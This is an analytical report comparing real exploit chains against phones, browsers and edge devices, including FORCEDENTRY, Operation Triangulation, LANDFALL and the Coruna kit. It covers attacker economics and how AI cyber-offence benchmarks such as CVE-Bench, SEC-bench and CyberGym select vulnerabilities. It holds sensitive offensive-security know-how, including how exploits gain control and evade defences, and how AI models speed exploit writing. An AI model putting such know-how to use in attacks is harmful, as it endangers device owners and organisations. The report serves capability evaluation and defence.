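Between July 2024 and February 2025, somebody uploaded six suspicious image files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. The files exploited CVE-2025-21042, a memory-corruption flaw in a library that Samsung phones use to read images. Project Zero (2025), Google's team for studying zero-days, found that the library miscalculated which parts of an image an editing instruction applied to and didn't check that those parts existed. A malicious file could therefore change data outside the image.

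The team calls the bug "quite shallow" and thinks someone could have found it by hand or by fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until something breaks). Half of the mistake was so basic that normal testing of the library should have exposed it.

Gaining control was harder, but not hard for a memory-corruption bug. Many such bugs at first let an attacker only crash the program, while this one immediately allowed chosen changes to memory at chosen distances from the image data. The image format also supplied editing instructions that the attackers could use for the rest of the work, and one file contained more than 5,000 of them in its final list alone. The attackers had to get around the randomised memory layout, and they wrote separate versions of the exploit for the two systems that Android has used to manage memory. But the library lacked the usual protections against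 redirecting a program, and Google Project Zero concluded that no defence other than the randomised layout had posed a significant hurdle.

The same mistake might have been much harder to exploit on a better-defended phone. The team thinks memory tagging, a hardware feature that catches many out-of-bounds accesses, would probably have stopped the attack.

Researchers disagree about whether this was a zero-day. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, says attackers exploited it as a zero-day to install spyware that the team named LANDFALL. Charrier and colleagues say Google has not confirmed zero-day exploitation. The dates support Unit 42's account because the files appeared months before Samsung's April 2025 patch, but an uploaded file doesn't prove that anyone's phone was compromised.

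It is also unclear how much the attackers could do with this flaw alone. It gave them all the photos and videos in the phone's shared media store, which Project Zero considers valuable enough to make a long chain unnecessary. LANDFALL's makers wanted more, including microphone recordings, calls and location. Unit 42 says that phone spyware typically requires several exploits and that this campaign may have used others, but it has not found any. The two views are compatible, since according to Google's review some attackers now settle for the lesser access that a single bug gives, while others add more flaws to get deeper into the phone.

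The attacker also had to deliver the images. The filenames suggest that they arrived over WhatsApp, which is designed not to download images automatically from unknown senders. Unless the attacker had a way around that, the target had to tap the image.

### From a web page to the kernel

Long chains are common where the target has many layers of defence. Chrome displays web pages in a process called the renderer, which has few privileges, so an attacker who controls it can't do much to the rest of the device. In one chain that Charrier and colleagues describe, the attackers combined a renderer flaw (CVE-2025-5419) with an out-of-bounds write in the software for Mali graphics chips (CVE-2025-6558) and a flaw in the Linux kernel's timers (CVE-2025-38352). The graphics software gave them a way out of the browser's sandbox. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so controlling it gives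 an attacker power over nearly everything else.

The hard part for the attackers was gaining control in three different programs and then making the whole sequence reliable. If each of the three steps worked a hypothetical 90% of the time, the chain would work only 73% of the time.

Such a chain also works on a limited range of devices. All the browser sandbox escapes that Google analysed in 2025 went through a component of the operating system or the hardware, rather than targeting the sandbox in general. Google saw a separate chain for phones with Qualcomm's graphics chips, so an attacker who wants to reach most Android users has to find and maintain several versions, which takes far more upkeep than a command injection in a firewall.

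Some sandbox escapes don't involve memory corruption. CVE-2025-2783 let attackers out of Chrome's sandbox on Windows because the browser failed to validate special values that stand for system resources. This type of flaw is closer to a missing check in a web application than to a use-after-free, but finding it required a detailed understanding of how Chrome's processes communicate.

### Two iPhone chains

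The spyware company NSO Group used an attack called FORCEDENTRY to install its Pegasus spyware on iPhones. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google Project Zero, describe the vulnerability it exploited as a "classic integer overflow". A count became too large for the space that held it and wrapped round to a small number, so the program reserved too little memory. The mistake was in an image decoder whose source code anyone could download. Beer and Groß still rank the exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen.

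Almost all of that sophistication went into gaining control. An attacker who exploits a browser can run JavaScript to calculate where things are in memory, but an image decoder offers no programming language and reads the file only once. So NSO's developers built a substitute from the format's commands for combining black and white pixels. More than 70,000 of these commands acted together as the circuits of a small computer, which could search memory and do arithmetic. The Samsung exploit also started from a basic error in an image library and used the image format's own commands, but its developers needed nothing so elaborate.

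The next stage escaped from the sandbox around the process that handled the image. Beer and Groß (2022) found that it used only logic flaws, so defences against memory corruption had no effect. It passed objects from one process to another in a form that led the receiving process to evaluate the attacker's instructions, using features Apple had built into the system. Someone sorting flaws by type might class this stage as deserialization and call it simple, but only a person who knew Apple's private software extremely well could have built it.

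NSO kept using this kind of entry point. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes another NSO attack that also came through an obscure compression format in an image sent over iMessage. The author at first wrongly guessed that this exploit would work much like FORCEDENTRY, but the developers had evidently found a different way to gain control.

In Operation Triangulation, another attack on iPhones, the most puzzling part was how the attackers found one of the flaws. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), whose employer Kaspersky was among the victims, call it the most sophisticated attack chain they had seen. It used four zero-days. The first was in a font instruction that dated from the early 1990s, and a later stage contained about 11,000 lines of code, mostly for reading and changing memory. Even after the attackers could change the kernel's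 memory, a hardware protection kept them out of its most sensitive regions. They bypassed that protection with a feature of Apple's chips that the phone's own firmware doesn't use.

That feature accepts data only if it comes with a correctly calculated code. Larin and colleagues found no sign of how the feature works in Apple's firmware or public source code, so they could not explain how the attackers had learned of it. A benchmark that supplied this vulnerability would remove the difficulty of learning about the feature, but one that supplied the FORCEDENTRY bug would still leave most of the work of exploiting it to be done.

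Phone chains can have easy parts too. Beer (2019) analysed an iPhone chain whose two vulnerabilities were unpatched when Google discovered it, and wrote that the kernel bug was "unfortunately, easy to find and exploit". The number of flaws in a chain mostly reflects how many barriers the target has, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to get past any one of them.

### Who uses which kind

In 2025, for the first time since it began tracking zero-days, Google attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Charrier and colleagues report that these vendors, which sell spyware and the exploits to install it, still focus mainly on phones and browsers. Their customers want people's messages, photos and locations, which are on phones, and phones have layered defences that attackers need exploit chains to get through.

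State espionage groups more often want to get into an organisation and stay there. Just over half of the zero-days Google attributed to them were in edge devices and security appliances. Groups linked to China used at least 10 zero-days in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and appear to share exploits with each other more readily than before. Google attributed no zero-days to North Korea in 2025, down from five in 2024.

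Google linked nine zero-days to groups that were probably or certainly after money, compared with five in 2024. Many were in enterprise products, including Oracle's E-Business Suite, where an extortion campaign followed months of intrusions. Two of the nine were reportedly used in attacks that ended in ransomware. These counts are small and cover only the cases in which Google could name a likely culprit.

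Criminals can also end up with difficult exploits first used by governments or surveillance vendors' customers, because exploits pass from one group of attackers to another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that form five full chains, the most advanced of which use non-public techniques. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a surveillance vendor's customer was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group ran it from compromised Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the kit on a large set of fake financial websites, where it installed software that stole cryptocurrency.

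Google doesn't know how the kit spread, though it suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Operation Triangulation had used two of the kit's vulnerabilities as zero-days. By the time the criminals deployed the kit, it worked only on iPhones with software from 2023 or earlier. Their campaign therefore relied on n-days, but its exploits were among the most elaborate that researchers have described. Malpedia's entry *Coruna* (2026) lists a second Google report, about another iPhone chain, DarkSword, that several groups had adopted.

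Such handovers make it harder to infer attackers' abilities from the flaws they use. An AI agent that could only run existing exploits might already match many real attackers, while one that could write a new exploit chain for phones would have an ability that very few attackers have.

### Attacks that nobody has dissected

Researchers found several of these attacks through luck or the attackers' mistakes. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group that investigates spyware, discovered FORCEDENTRY while examining a Saudi activist's phone. It believed that NSO had been using the exploit since at least February 2021, about seven months before Apple's patch. Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) relays that Operation Triangulation compromised iPhones over four years and that many of them belonged to employees of Kaspersky, a security company, which made discovery more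 likely. Unit 42 came across the first LANDFALL files in mid-2025 while looking for an iPhone exploit. The files had been on VirusTotal for about a year by then.

The attackers also tried to avoid discovery. FORCEDENTRY deleted the file that delivered it. Triangulation cleared its traces from the phone and checked the victim's identity before it delivered the later stages. Coruna stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk, or if the user is browsing privately. A group that took such precautions, chose few targets and avoided security companies might never appear in any sample.

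Even a captured exploit can be incomplete. Beer and Groß could follow FORCEDENTRY only until it fetched its next stage from NSO's server. In 2021 they also knew that NSO sold similar exploits for Android, but they had no samples. The dissected attacks therefore probably exclude some of the most careful work by surveillance vendors and governments.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Researchers write long analyses of exploits that impress them, while a routine path traversal may get a short advisory and a patch. Difficult attacks therefore make up a larger share of dissected attacks than of all detected attacks. How the two biases balance out is unknown, and a proportion calculated from famous cases would be meaningless.

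Some of the flaws in these attacks are also missing from CVE records, even though researchers have the exploits. Google lists no CVE for 11 of Coruna's 23 exploits, including all five that bypass Apple's protection against forged pointers, though it says the list may change as its analysis continues. SonicWall fixed the deserialization flaw in its gateway without assigning a CVE. Samsung's image flaw got a CVE number in September 2025, five months after the patch. Anyone who rebuilt these attacks from CVE records alone would miss the middle step of the simple SonicWall chain and almost half the exploits in Coruna, a very sophisticated kit.

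## How much effort attackers spend and why they choose simple flaws

Writing the 23 exploits in Coruna took a lot of work, but the criminals who put the kit on fake financial websites only had to run it. Most attackers probably also run exploits that someone else wrote. If an exploit already works and enough of its targets remain unpatched, an attacker gains little by building another. This could explain why attackers rely so much on simple and familiar flaws, even if some of them could exploit harder ones.

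### When another exploit is worth building

Suppose a criminal has an exploit for a program that runs on a million machines. The owners will patch the program slowly. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) cites a study in which companies took more than 200 days to update 90% of their machines. At that pace, 100,000 machines would still be vulnerable after 200 days and 10,000 after 400. A second exploit for the same version of the program would mostly work on machines that the first one already works on.

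Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turn this reasoning into mathematics. A work-averse attacker doesn't engineer a complex new exploit while existing ones give satisfactory results. The model covers mass attackers, who go after many targets of low value, and leaves out groups that pursue a few valuable ones. It assumes that a new exploit has a large one-off cost, that keeping an old one working costs almost nothing, and that the pool of vulnerable machines shrinks at a constant rate as owners patch. Attackers care about expected profit, and value money now more than money later. Under these assumptions, the best time to add the next exploit is

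T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − ΔN × δ/(λ + δ)]

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each compromised machine, and ΔN is the number of extra machines the exploit would reach. The patching rate is λ, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. C/r is roughly the number of compromised machines needed to pay for the exploit. The attacker therefore waits longer if the exploit is expensive and less if it would reach many new machines. If both flaws are in the same version of the same program, ΔN is zero and the attacker has no reason to hurry. Using ordinary discount rates, Allodi and colleagues estimate that the minimum wait is between 100 and 400 days.

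### What the attack records show

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on data from the antivirus company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They matched the signatures Symantec's software uses to recognise attacks to CVEs, and built about 2.3 million records of one attack followed by another on similar machines.

In every category of software, the second attack most often targeted the same vulnerability as the first. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, attackers used the same exploits in about 20% of cases. They rarely attacked two different flaws in one version of a program, although the results for server software were mixed.

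Internet Explorer 7 was an exception. Attackers used two memory-corruption flaws in that version, although the model predicts they wouldn't bother with a second. The public exploit code for the second flaw was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the first, so the second exploit took almost no extra work.

The evidence that attackers prefer simple flaws is weaker. Allodi and colleagues couldn't observe how much effort an exploit took to develop, so they used the CVSS complexity rating, which is a poor guide to effort. Their regression also doesn't measure attackers' choices directly. When the second flaw in a pair of attacks had low complexity, 27% to 37% fewer machines received both attacks, depending on the statistical method. They suggest that an exploit that takes less effort to develop needs fewer victims to be worthwhile. That explanation fits their model, but others might too,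 and the model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked.

Reusing an exploit is also different from choosing a simple flaw. The Internet Explorer exploits show that mass attackers will use memory corruption when the code is available. Copying or renting an old browser exploit may take a criminal less effort than writing a new one for a command injection flaw.

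Other research finds that mass attackers use very few exploits. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that exploit kits, the packages criminals rent to attack visitors to a website, drove millions of attacks with at most five to ten exploits each, and more recently with three or four. But much of this evidence is old. Allodi and colleagues assembled their data in 2013, mostly from people's computers, and the economics may be different for the firewalls and WordPress plugins that attackers exploit today.

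Allodi and colleagues accept that the same pattern could arise if only a handful of people can write reliable exploits and everyone else must wait for them. They think this explanation is unlikely, because criminals trade many long-lived exploits in competitive markets, but they can't rule it out without observing the developers at work.

### Groups that could do harder things

If attackers chose simple flaws mainly because they lacked skill, the most capable groups should behave very differently from the rest. Di Tizio and colleagues studied 86 "advanced persistent threats", organised groups that pursue chosen targets. Many work for governments, but some, such as FIN8, are criminals. They used more than 500 public reports to compile a list of 352 campaigns between 2008 and 2020.

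Fewer than half of these campaigns, 162, used any software vulnerability. Of those, 119 (73%) used only vulnerabilities that already had a published CVE. The other 43, or 12% of all campaigns, used at least one vulnerability before its CVE was published. Phishing aimed at particular people was much more common, appearing in about 250 campaigns, often to deliver an exploit.

Attackers first exploited about 40% of the CVEs in the dataset before the CVEs were published, but many groups used the same flaws for months or years afterwards. Only eight groups exploited CVEs that no other group in the study used. So even capable attackers mostly used old discoveries, including other people's.

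This is the best evidence that known flaws are often enough for skilled attackers, but Di Tizio and colleagues don't measure how simple the flaws were. Microsoft Office was the most frequent target, and Adobe's Flash Player was second among ordinary applications. Exploits for such programs often involve memory corruption. Only seven campaigns exploited a vulnerability in an application open to the internet. State groups have since turned to edge devices, where simple flaws are more common, so they probably use a different mix of flaws now.

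Public reports also miss some campaigns, probably including the most careful ones. A report may date a campaign to when somebody noticed it, which could make an exploit that began as a zero-day look like an n-day. Both errors would make the share of campaigns relying on known flaws look too high. They would have to be large to reverse a result of 119 to 43, but that is possible with covert attacks.

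### How long an exploit takes to write

Direct measures of effort are scarce because attackers don't publish how long their work takes. The best source is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND. It uses records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, spanning 2002 to 2016, from a private research group known by the pseudonym BUSBY. The group took a median of 22 days to develop a fully functioning exploit after finding an exploitable vulnerability.

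According to the slides for Ablon's talk on the study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the group finished over 70% of the exploits within 31 days. Of the flaws, 110 were memory corruption and 41 were other mistakes in handling memory. Ablon found no statistically significant relationship between the kind of flaw and development time, probably because there was too little data. We therefore can't tell from these records how much longer memory corruption takes to exploit than, say, an authentication bypass.

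The benchmark figure is much smaller. Zhu, Kang and colleagues needed 5 to 24 person-hours to set up and reproduce each vulnerability in *CVE-Bench*. They started from a published proof of concept if there was one, and otherwise from the CVE description and any patch. For a flaw in a WordPress plugin for online courses, for example, the patch showed them which page lacked a permission check.

The BUSBY and CVE-Bench times can't be compared precisely, because BUSBY's 22 days may include days when nobody worked on the exploit, or days when several people did, and the two teams were doing different jobs. If 22 days contain about 16 working days of eight hours, a typical BUSBY exploit would have taken 128 hours, or between 5 and 26 times as long as a CVE-Bench task.

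BUSBY had to turn a privately discovered vulnerability into a working exploit without public instructions. Ablon treats the group as a stand-in for a government's exploit developers, who need exploits that work on real targets. Zhu and colleagues had public information about the flaw and only had to show that an attack succeeded on a copy of the application they had set up themselves. Some of their hours went into installing that copy, a step an attacker can skip if the victim already runs the application. Neither figure includes the time spent finding the vulnerability.

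Both figures also leave out failures. BUSBY failed to exploit some of the vulnerabilities it found, and CVE-Bench excludes flaws that its builders couldn't reproduce. The 22 days therefore apply to successful exploits by experienced specialists, and the 5 to 24 hours to flaws that a university team could get working. The figures suggest that exploiting a known web flaw usually takes hours and that developing a new zero-day exploit often takes weeks, but they don't show how long either would take an ordinary criminal.

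A month's work is also not much for a government or a spyware company. BUSBY's vulnerabilities stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years, so an exploit could remain useful long after it was written. Ablon and Bogart say attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep up with patches, while organisations that don't can be attacked through flaws that already have fixes. So a group that can write a zero-day exploit in a month may have no reason to use it on most of its targets.

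### Why calendar time is a poor measure

There is far more data on the delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation. VulnCheck gives the following breakdown for the 495 flaws it added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
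| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. These figures do not establish that a typical exploit takes nearly three months to write or that attackers have become a third faster.

An attacker may write an exploit within hours of reading a CVE but not use it for months, because an older exploit still works. The work-averse model predicts long delays even for easy exploits, as long as the attacker has another profitable option. Conversely, a team may spend a year on a difficult phone exploit and use it before the CVE exists. VulnCheck would then record a delay of zero or less, as it did for the FortiWeb path traversal, which was easy to exploit.

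The delay also depends on when the CVE is published, which can be months after a patch, and when somebody notices and reports an attack. Attackers control neither, and better decoys could shorten the measured delay without any change in what attackers do. Fast exploitation also doesn't necessarily mean that a product is easy to attack. VulnCheck found that exploitation came faster in security tools and device-management software than in most other categories, and suggests this is because these products are widely deployed and give extensive access.

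The median fell partly because the mix of flaws entering the catalogue changed. Flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of entries in 2025 to 30% in early 2026, and the share exploited on or before publication fell from 29% to 23%. When older flaws make up a smaller share of entries, the median can drop even if attackers take just as long to exploit new ones.

Another project, the Zero Day Clock, produces very different numbers. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports the project's mean time to exploitation for 2026 as just over one day, with 73.2% of exploited flaws being zero-days. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) gives an average of under 20 hours from the same project, but warns that the data may be less relevant than they seem. One likely problem is that a flaw published this year can't yet have a delay of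 two years. If the project groups flaws by year of publication, the 2026 average will look too short because it leaves out flaws that attackers will exploit later.

VulnCheck's counts are more useful for testing the economic argument than its data on delays. Published CVEs rose by 45% over the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. We would expect this gap if attackers already had enough working exploits, though some of the new flaws may not have been exploited yet, or their exploitation may not have been detected.

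### What could change the mix

Attackers may choose simple flaws because those flaws are enough or because they lack the skill for harder ones, and these explanations partly overlap. An attacker with little skill has a very high C in the model, since they would have to learn the work or pay someone else to do it. An expert has a lower C but may still gain nothing from a harder exploit. Evidence from skilled groups suggests that known flaws are often enough for them. Ordinary criminals may also find simple flaws sufficient, or they may lack the skill for harder ones, and we can't tell which from the attack records.

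In either case, the flaws attackers use now are a poor guide to what they would use if conditions changed. Ablon's slides show that protections introduced around 2007 changed which buffer overflows the BUSBY group exploited, those in the stack or those in the heap (two areas of a program's memory), evidently because the old kind had become less useful.

If vendors removed most command injections and missing login checks, some attackers would presumably move to memory corruption, and others would stop using vulnerabilities. More than half of the campaigns Di Tizio and colleagues studied used no vulnerabilities, so phishing and stolen passwords may be easier substitutes.

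Faster patching would clearly make old exploits much less valuable, but it might not lead attackers to replace them sooner. Di Tizio and colleagues estimate that a company that installed every update immediately would have been exposed to 22% of the campaigns against five common products, compared with 58% for a company that waited a month. (This assumes that the update came first whenever an update and an attack fell in the same month.) A new exploit would also lose its targets sooner, so in Allodi and colleagues' formula, faster patching lengthens the wait for the next exploit if nothing else changes. Attackers who need a constant supply of victims might find that exploits are no longer profitable.

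AI could change the mix of flaws attackers exploit by lowering C, the cost of a new exploit. Allodi and colleagues note that when C is zero, their model describes the all-powerful attacker of traditional security models, who exploits any available flaw. The Internet Explorer exception is a small example of behavior near that point, since attackers used a second exploit once it cost almost nothing.

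AI would probably make simple exploits cheaper too, but attackers could still move to harder flaws without becoming more ambitious. Suppose a simple exploit costs $2,000, and a hard one costs $50,000 but would earn $20,000 more. The attacker chooses the simple one. If AI cuts both costs to a tenth, the hard exploit costs only $4,800 more than the simple one and is now worth building. These invented numbers leave out the costs of reaching targets and making money from them, which AI may not reduce as much.

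Something like the necessary fall in effort may already be happening. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes tests in which a model turned browser patches into working exploits within hours. Attackers' behaviour has changed less so far. In Google's counts, zero-days rose from about 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, while exploited n-days roughly doubled, from about three a month to nearly seven. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) quotes Google as suggesting that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patches and published flaws than to look for new ones. Google offers this only as a possibility, but it is what an attacker trying to avoid work would do while enough targets remain unpatched.

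## Which vulnerabilities AI benchmarks contain

To include a flaw in a benchmark, its builders have to obtain the vulnerable software, rebuild it in a container, confirm that the flaw still works there and check an agent's answer automatically. Attackers pick flaws they can profit from. A benchmark may therefore include an obscure bug in an open-source video library but omit a firewall flaw that attackers have used against thousands of companies, because the builders could not obtain the firewall's software.

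### Six benchmarks compared

Two of the best-known benchmarks, *CVE-Bench* and *BountyBench*, focus on web applications and have 40 tasks each. *CVE-Bench* uses critical flaws from a few weeks of 2024. (An unrelated benchmark has the same name, as Lee, Zhang and colleagues note in *SEC-bench* (2025).) *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures agents' work in dollars, using the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describe *BountyBench*'s tasks as 40 real CVEs in nine risk categories.

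The other four benchmarks mostly contain memory-corruption vulnerabilities. SEC-bench has 200 CVEs in C and C++ programs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 1,507 flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. ExploitGym reuses many of these flaws and adds others from V8 and the Linux kernel. ExploitBench has 41 bugs, all in V8.

| Benchmark and tasks | Source of flaws | Software | Kinds of mistake | What the agent is told | What counts as success |
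|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, 40 | Critical CVEs in the US National Vulnerability Database | Open-source web applications | Mostly web flaws, such as SQL injection and missing permission checks | The application's address and a list of goals, plus the CVE description in the one-day setting | Any one of eight goals, such as reading the database |
| BountyBench, 40 | Bug bounty programmes | Web applications | Nine risk categories | Varies between its detection, exploitation and patching tasks | Hand-written checks |
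| SEC-bench, 200 | CVEs in the open database OSV | 29 C and C++ projects | Memory corruption | A description, a crash report and the source code | The expected crash |
| CyberGym, 1,507 | OSS-Fuzz | 188 open-source projects | Memory corruption and related errors | A description and the source code, in the main setting | A crash before the patch and none after it |
| ExploitGym, 898 | CyberGym, OSV, and V8 and Linux bug reports | 161 ordinary projects, V8 and the Linux kernel | Mostly memory corruption | A description, the source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Unauthorised code execution through the intended flaw |
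| ExploitBench, 41 | V8 bugs reported since 2024 | V8 | Browser-engine flaws, such as type confusion | A description, the source code and the patch | Up to 16 capabilities, ending in code execution |

The table includes only SEC-bench's exploit-related task. In a second SEC-bench task, the agent must fix the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also covers discovery and patching.

### A crash is not control

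SEC-bench and CyberGym both use sanitizers to judge success. Sanitizers are checks, added to a program by a compiler, that stop the program and print a report as soon as it uses memory it shouldn't. In CyberGym, the agent's input must cause such a crash in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. In SEC-bench, the report must show the right kind of error in the right place.

Such a crash proves that the flaw is real and that an input can reach it, but an attacker usually needs much more. Lee and Brumley arrange ExploitBench's 16 capabilities in five tiers. The first two capabilities involve reaching the patched code, and the next three involve triggering the bug. Four more give control within V8's memory area, five extend that control to the rest of the process, and the last two give control over what the program does. A success in CyberGym corresponds roughly to the second tier,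 which leaves 11 of the 16 capabilities. The comparison is loose because an ordinary program has fewer barriers than V8.

Sanitizers can also stop a program that would otherwise have kept running unharmed. In one ExploitGym task, the input given to the agent makes a debug build of V8 fail an internal check, but it only produces an ordinary error message in the normal build. The agent has to work out how the same bug could do damage in the normal build. For the 520 tasks in ordinary programs, Wang and colleagues had to rebuild every program without sanitizers, because sanitizers would have stopped each attack at its first illegal use of memory.

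Some crashes can't be turned into exploits. CyberGym has 28 types of crash, including null pointer dereferences, where the program tries to use an address that points to nothing and usually just stops. ExploitGym acknowledges that some of its tasks may be impossible, because it doesn't have a working exploit for each one. Agents have solved 239 tasks between them with defences turned off, so at least that many are possible. Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities, by contrast, contain only flaws that somebody managed to exploit, so ExploitGym may be harder than a random selection of the memory-corruption flaws attackers use, even before we consider the skill each exploit takes.

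This problem is probably smaller for some ExploitGym tasks than for others. Some of the Linux tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit working exploits, so those flaws are known to be exploitable. The rest come from syzbot, which finds kernel bugs by fuzzing. The V8 tasks also come from both human reports and fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues think the human-reported bugs are more likely to have a clear, exploitable impact.

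Lee and Brumley write that existing benchmarks treat a crash as success. That is true of SEC-bench and CyberGym but not of ExploitGym or CVE-Bench. They also describe CVE-Bench as using fuzzing programs and sanitizers, which doesn't match its builders' own account. *CVE-Bench* runs complete web applications and checks whether the agent has achieved one of these goals:

- make the site unresponsive
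- read the server's files
- create a file on the server
- read a secret database table
- change the database
- log in as the administrator
- raise an ordinary user's privileges
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address

Some of these goals would be much more useful to an attacker than others. For each CVE, the builders reproduced one attack as a reference. Of the 40 reference attacks, nine read the database, nine create a file, and six raise a user's privileges. Seven only make the site unresponsive, which gives the attacker no access. One of those seven concerns CVE-2024-4323 in Fluent Bit, a program that collects logs. The vulnerability's public record describes memory corruption that may also allow code execution, but an agent can pass just by taking the service down.

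### How CVE-Bench chose its flaws

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues started with CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 that had a critical severity score. They kept only flaws in free and open-source web applications that they could reproduce and that did not depend on one platform, which excluded Windows-only cases.

They don't report how many candidates they started with or how many each filter removed. This matters most for the last filter, which removed flaws they couldn't reproduce. If it removed only two or three, it hardly affected the benchmark's difficulty. If it removed a hundred, the 40 that remain are probably easier, or at least much better documented, than the original candidates.

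To build SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues started with 38,201 vulnerabilities. Only 4,836 had enough documentation, and 898 of those also had a sanitizer report. AI agents then tried to build the software, reproduce the vulnerability and write a working patch. They succeeded at all three steps for 200 vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the original number.

The agents built 81.7% of the 898 candidates, or about 734. They reproduced the flaw in 39.4% of those, or about 289, and got a working patch for 69.2% of the flaws they reproduced. Failed reproduction therefore eliminated about 445 candidates, far more than failed builds (164) or failed patches (89).

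So an AI agent had already triggered every flaw in SEC-bench, often with a proof of concept from the original bug report. The test is still meaningful, because the agent under test doesn't get that proof of concept, but the selection must favour flaws that agents can handle. This kind of filter will also tend to remove badly documented flaws, since Lee and colleagues cite research in which nearly 40% of public disclosures had no working proof of concept or needed manual repair.

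CyberGym's filters also favour well-documented bugs. OSS-Fuzz supplies a crashing input for every bug, so reproduction was less of an obstacle. However, Wang and colleagues removed bugs whose developers' notes about the fix lacked enough information, such as the approximate location and cause. A language model turned the remaining notes into the descriptions that agents receive, which have a median length of 24 words. An attacker studying a vendor's unexplained patch may have less information.

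CVE-Bench's builders spent hours reproducing each flaw themselves, so they probably filtered out a smaller share of flaws than SEC-bench did, but their selection is likely biased in the same direction.

### What a critical score implies

The requirement for a critical score affects CVE-Bench more than it may seem to. "Critical" means a CVSS base score of at least 9.0, and almost no flaw with high attack complexity can score that much. The reason is in the formula for version 3.1, which starts from two quantities:

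Damage = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 when the harm is high, so damage can't exceed 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915. In the second line, AV depends on where the attacker must be, PR on what account they need, and UI on whether a victim has to do something. Each of these three is 0.85 at its most favourable to the attacker. AC, or attack complexity, is 0.77 when low and 0.44 when high, so exploitability can reach 3.89 with low complexity but only 2.22 with high complexity.

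The next step depends on scope, meaning whether the harm spreads from the faulty component to something under separate control. If the harm doesn't spread, the score is 6.42 × damage + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place. The highest possible score with high complexity is 5.87 + 2.22 = 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1.

If the scope changes, the formula replaces the first term with 7.52 × (damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (damage − 0.02)¹⁵, which is at most 6.05. It also multiplies the total by 1.08, though scores can't go above 10. The highest score with high complexity is therefore 1.08 × (6.05 + 2.22) = 8.93, which rounds up to 9.0.

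| Highest possible score | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low attack complexity | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| High attack complexity | 8.1 | 9.0 |

Any flaw that scores above 9.0 must therefore have low attack complexity. In *CVE-Bench*, 39 of the 40 flaws score above 9.0. The other, in the AI chat application Lobe Chat, scores exactly 9.0, so we can't tell its complexity from the score alone. These counts correct an error in the paper's summary of scores, which adds up to 39 flaws instead of 40 because it counts one flaw above 9.8, while the full list has two, at 9.9 and 10.0.

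The complexity field doesn't measure skill, so a low rating doesn't prove that the 39 flaws are easy to exploit. Ten of the last twelve flaws CISA added in 2025 also had low complexity, so judged by this field alone, the flaws in CVE-Bench aren't very different from those attackers use.

At least 53% of CVE-Bench's flaws would pass Beardsley's test for flaws that an attacker can use directly, compared with 32% of the entries in CISA KEV. These are the 21 flaws that score exactly 9.8. Only one combination of ratings gives that score: the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs no account or action by a victim, and can do high damage of all three kinds without a change of scope. Some flaws with other scores may also pass.

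The threshold also removes many flaws that attackers use. If the scope is unchanged, a flaw that requires an ordinary account or needs a victim to open a file, as the WinRAR flaw did, can't score above 8.8. A flaw that requires a foothold on the machine can't score above 8.4. Later steps of an exploit chain often need such a foothold, so choosing critical flaws tends to select the first step of an attack and omit the rest.

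### The software attackers target

CVE-Bench's mix of software partly resembles the mix attackers target. Content management systems account for 12 of its 40 flaws (30%), and 11 of those are in WordPress or its plugins. In VulnCheck's catalogue, content management systems account for one-third of the flaws added in the first half of 2026, and WordPress plugins make up much of that share. The content management flaws in CVE-Bench probably also involve much the same kinds of mistake as those attackers exploit.

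AI software makes up a larger share of Zhu and colleagues' benchmark than of the flaws attackers exploit. Seven of the benchmark's flaws (18%) are in AI or machine-learning applications, compared with 28 of the 495 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data (6%). But the two have come to overlap more since Zhu and colleagues chose their flaws. Three of the seven are in LoLLMs, a tool for running language models, and VulnCheck now lists LoLLMs among the AI products attackers have exploited.

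Some of the other applications, including a payroll system, a billing system and an online medicine shop, look like unlikely targets because they are apparently small projects with few users. An attacker who needs many victims would have little reason to write exploits for them, even easy ones. Their flaws may be simpler than those in widely used products, which more people have examined, but nobody has measured this for CVE-Bench.

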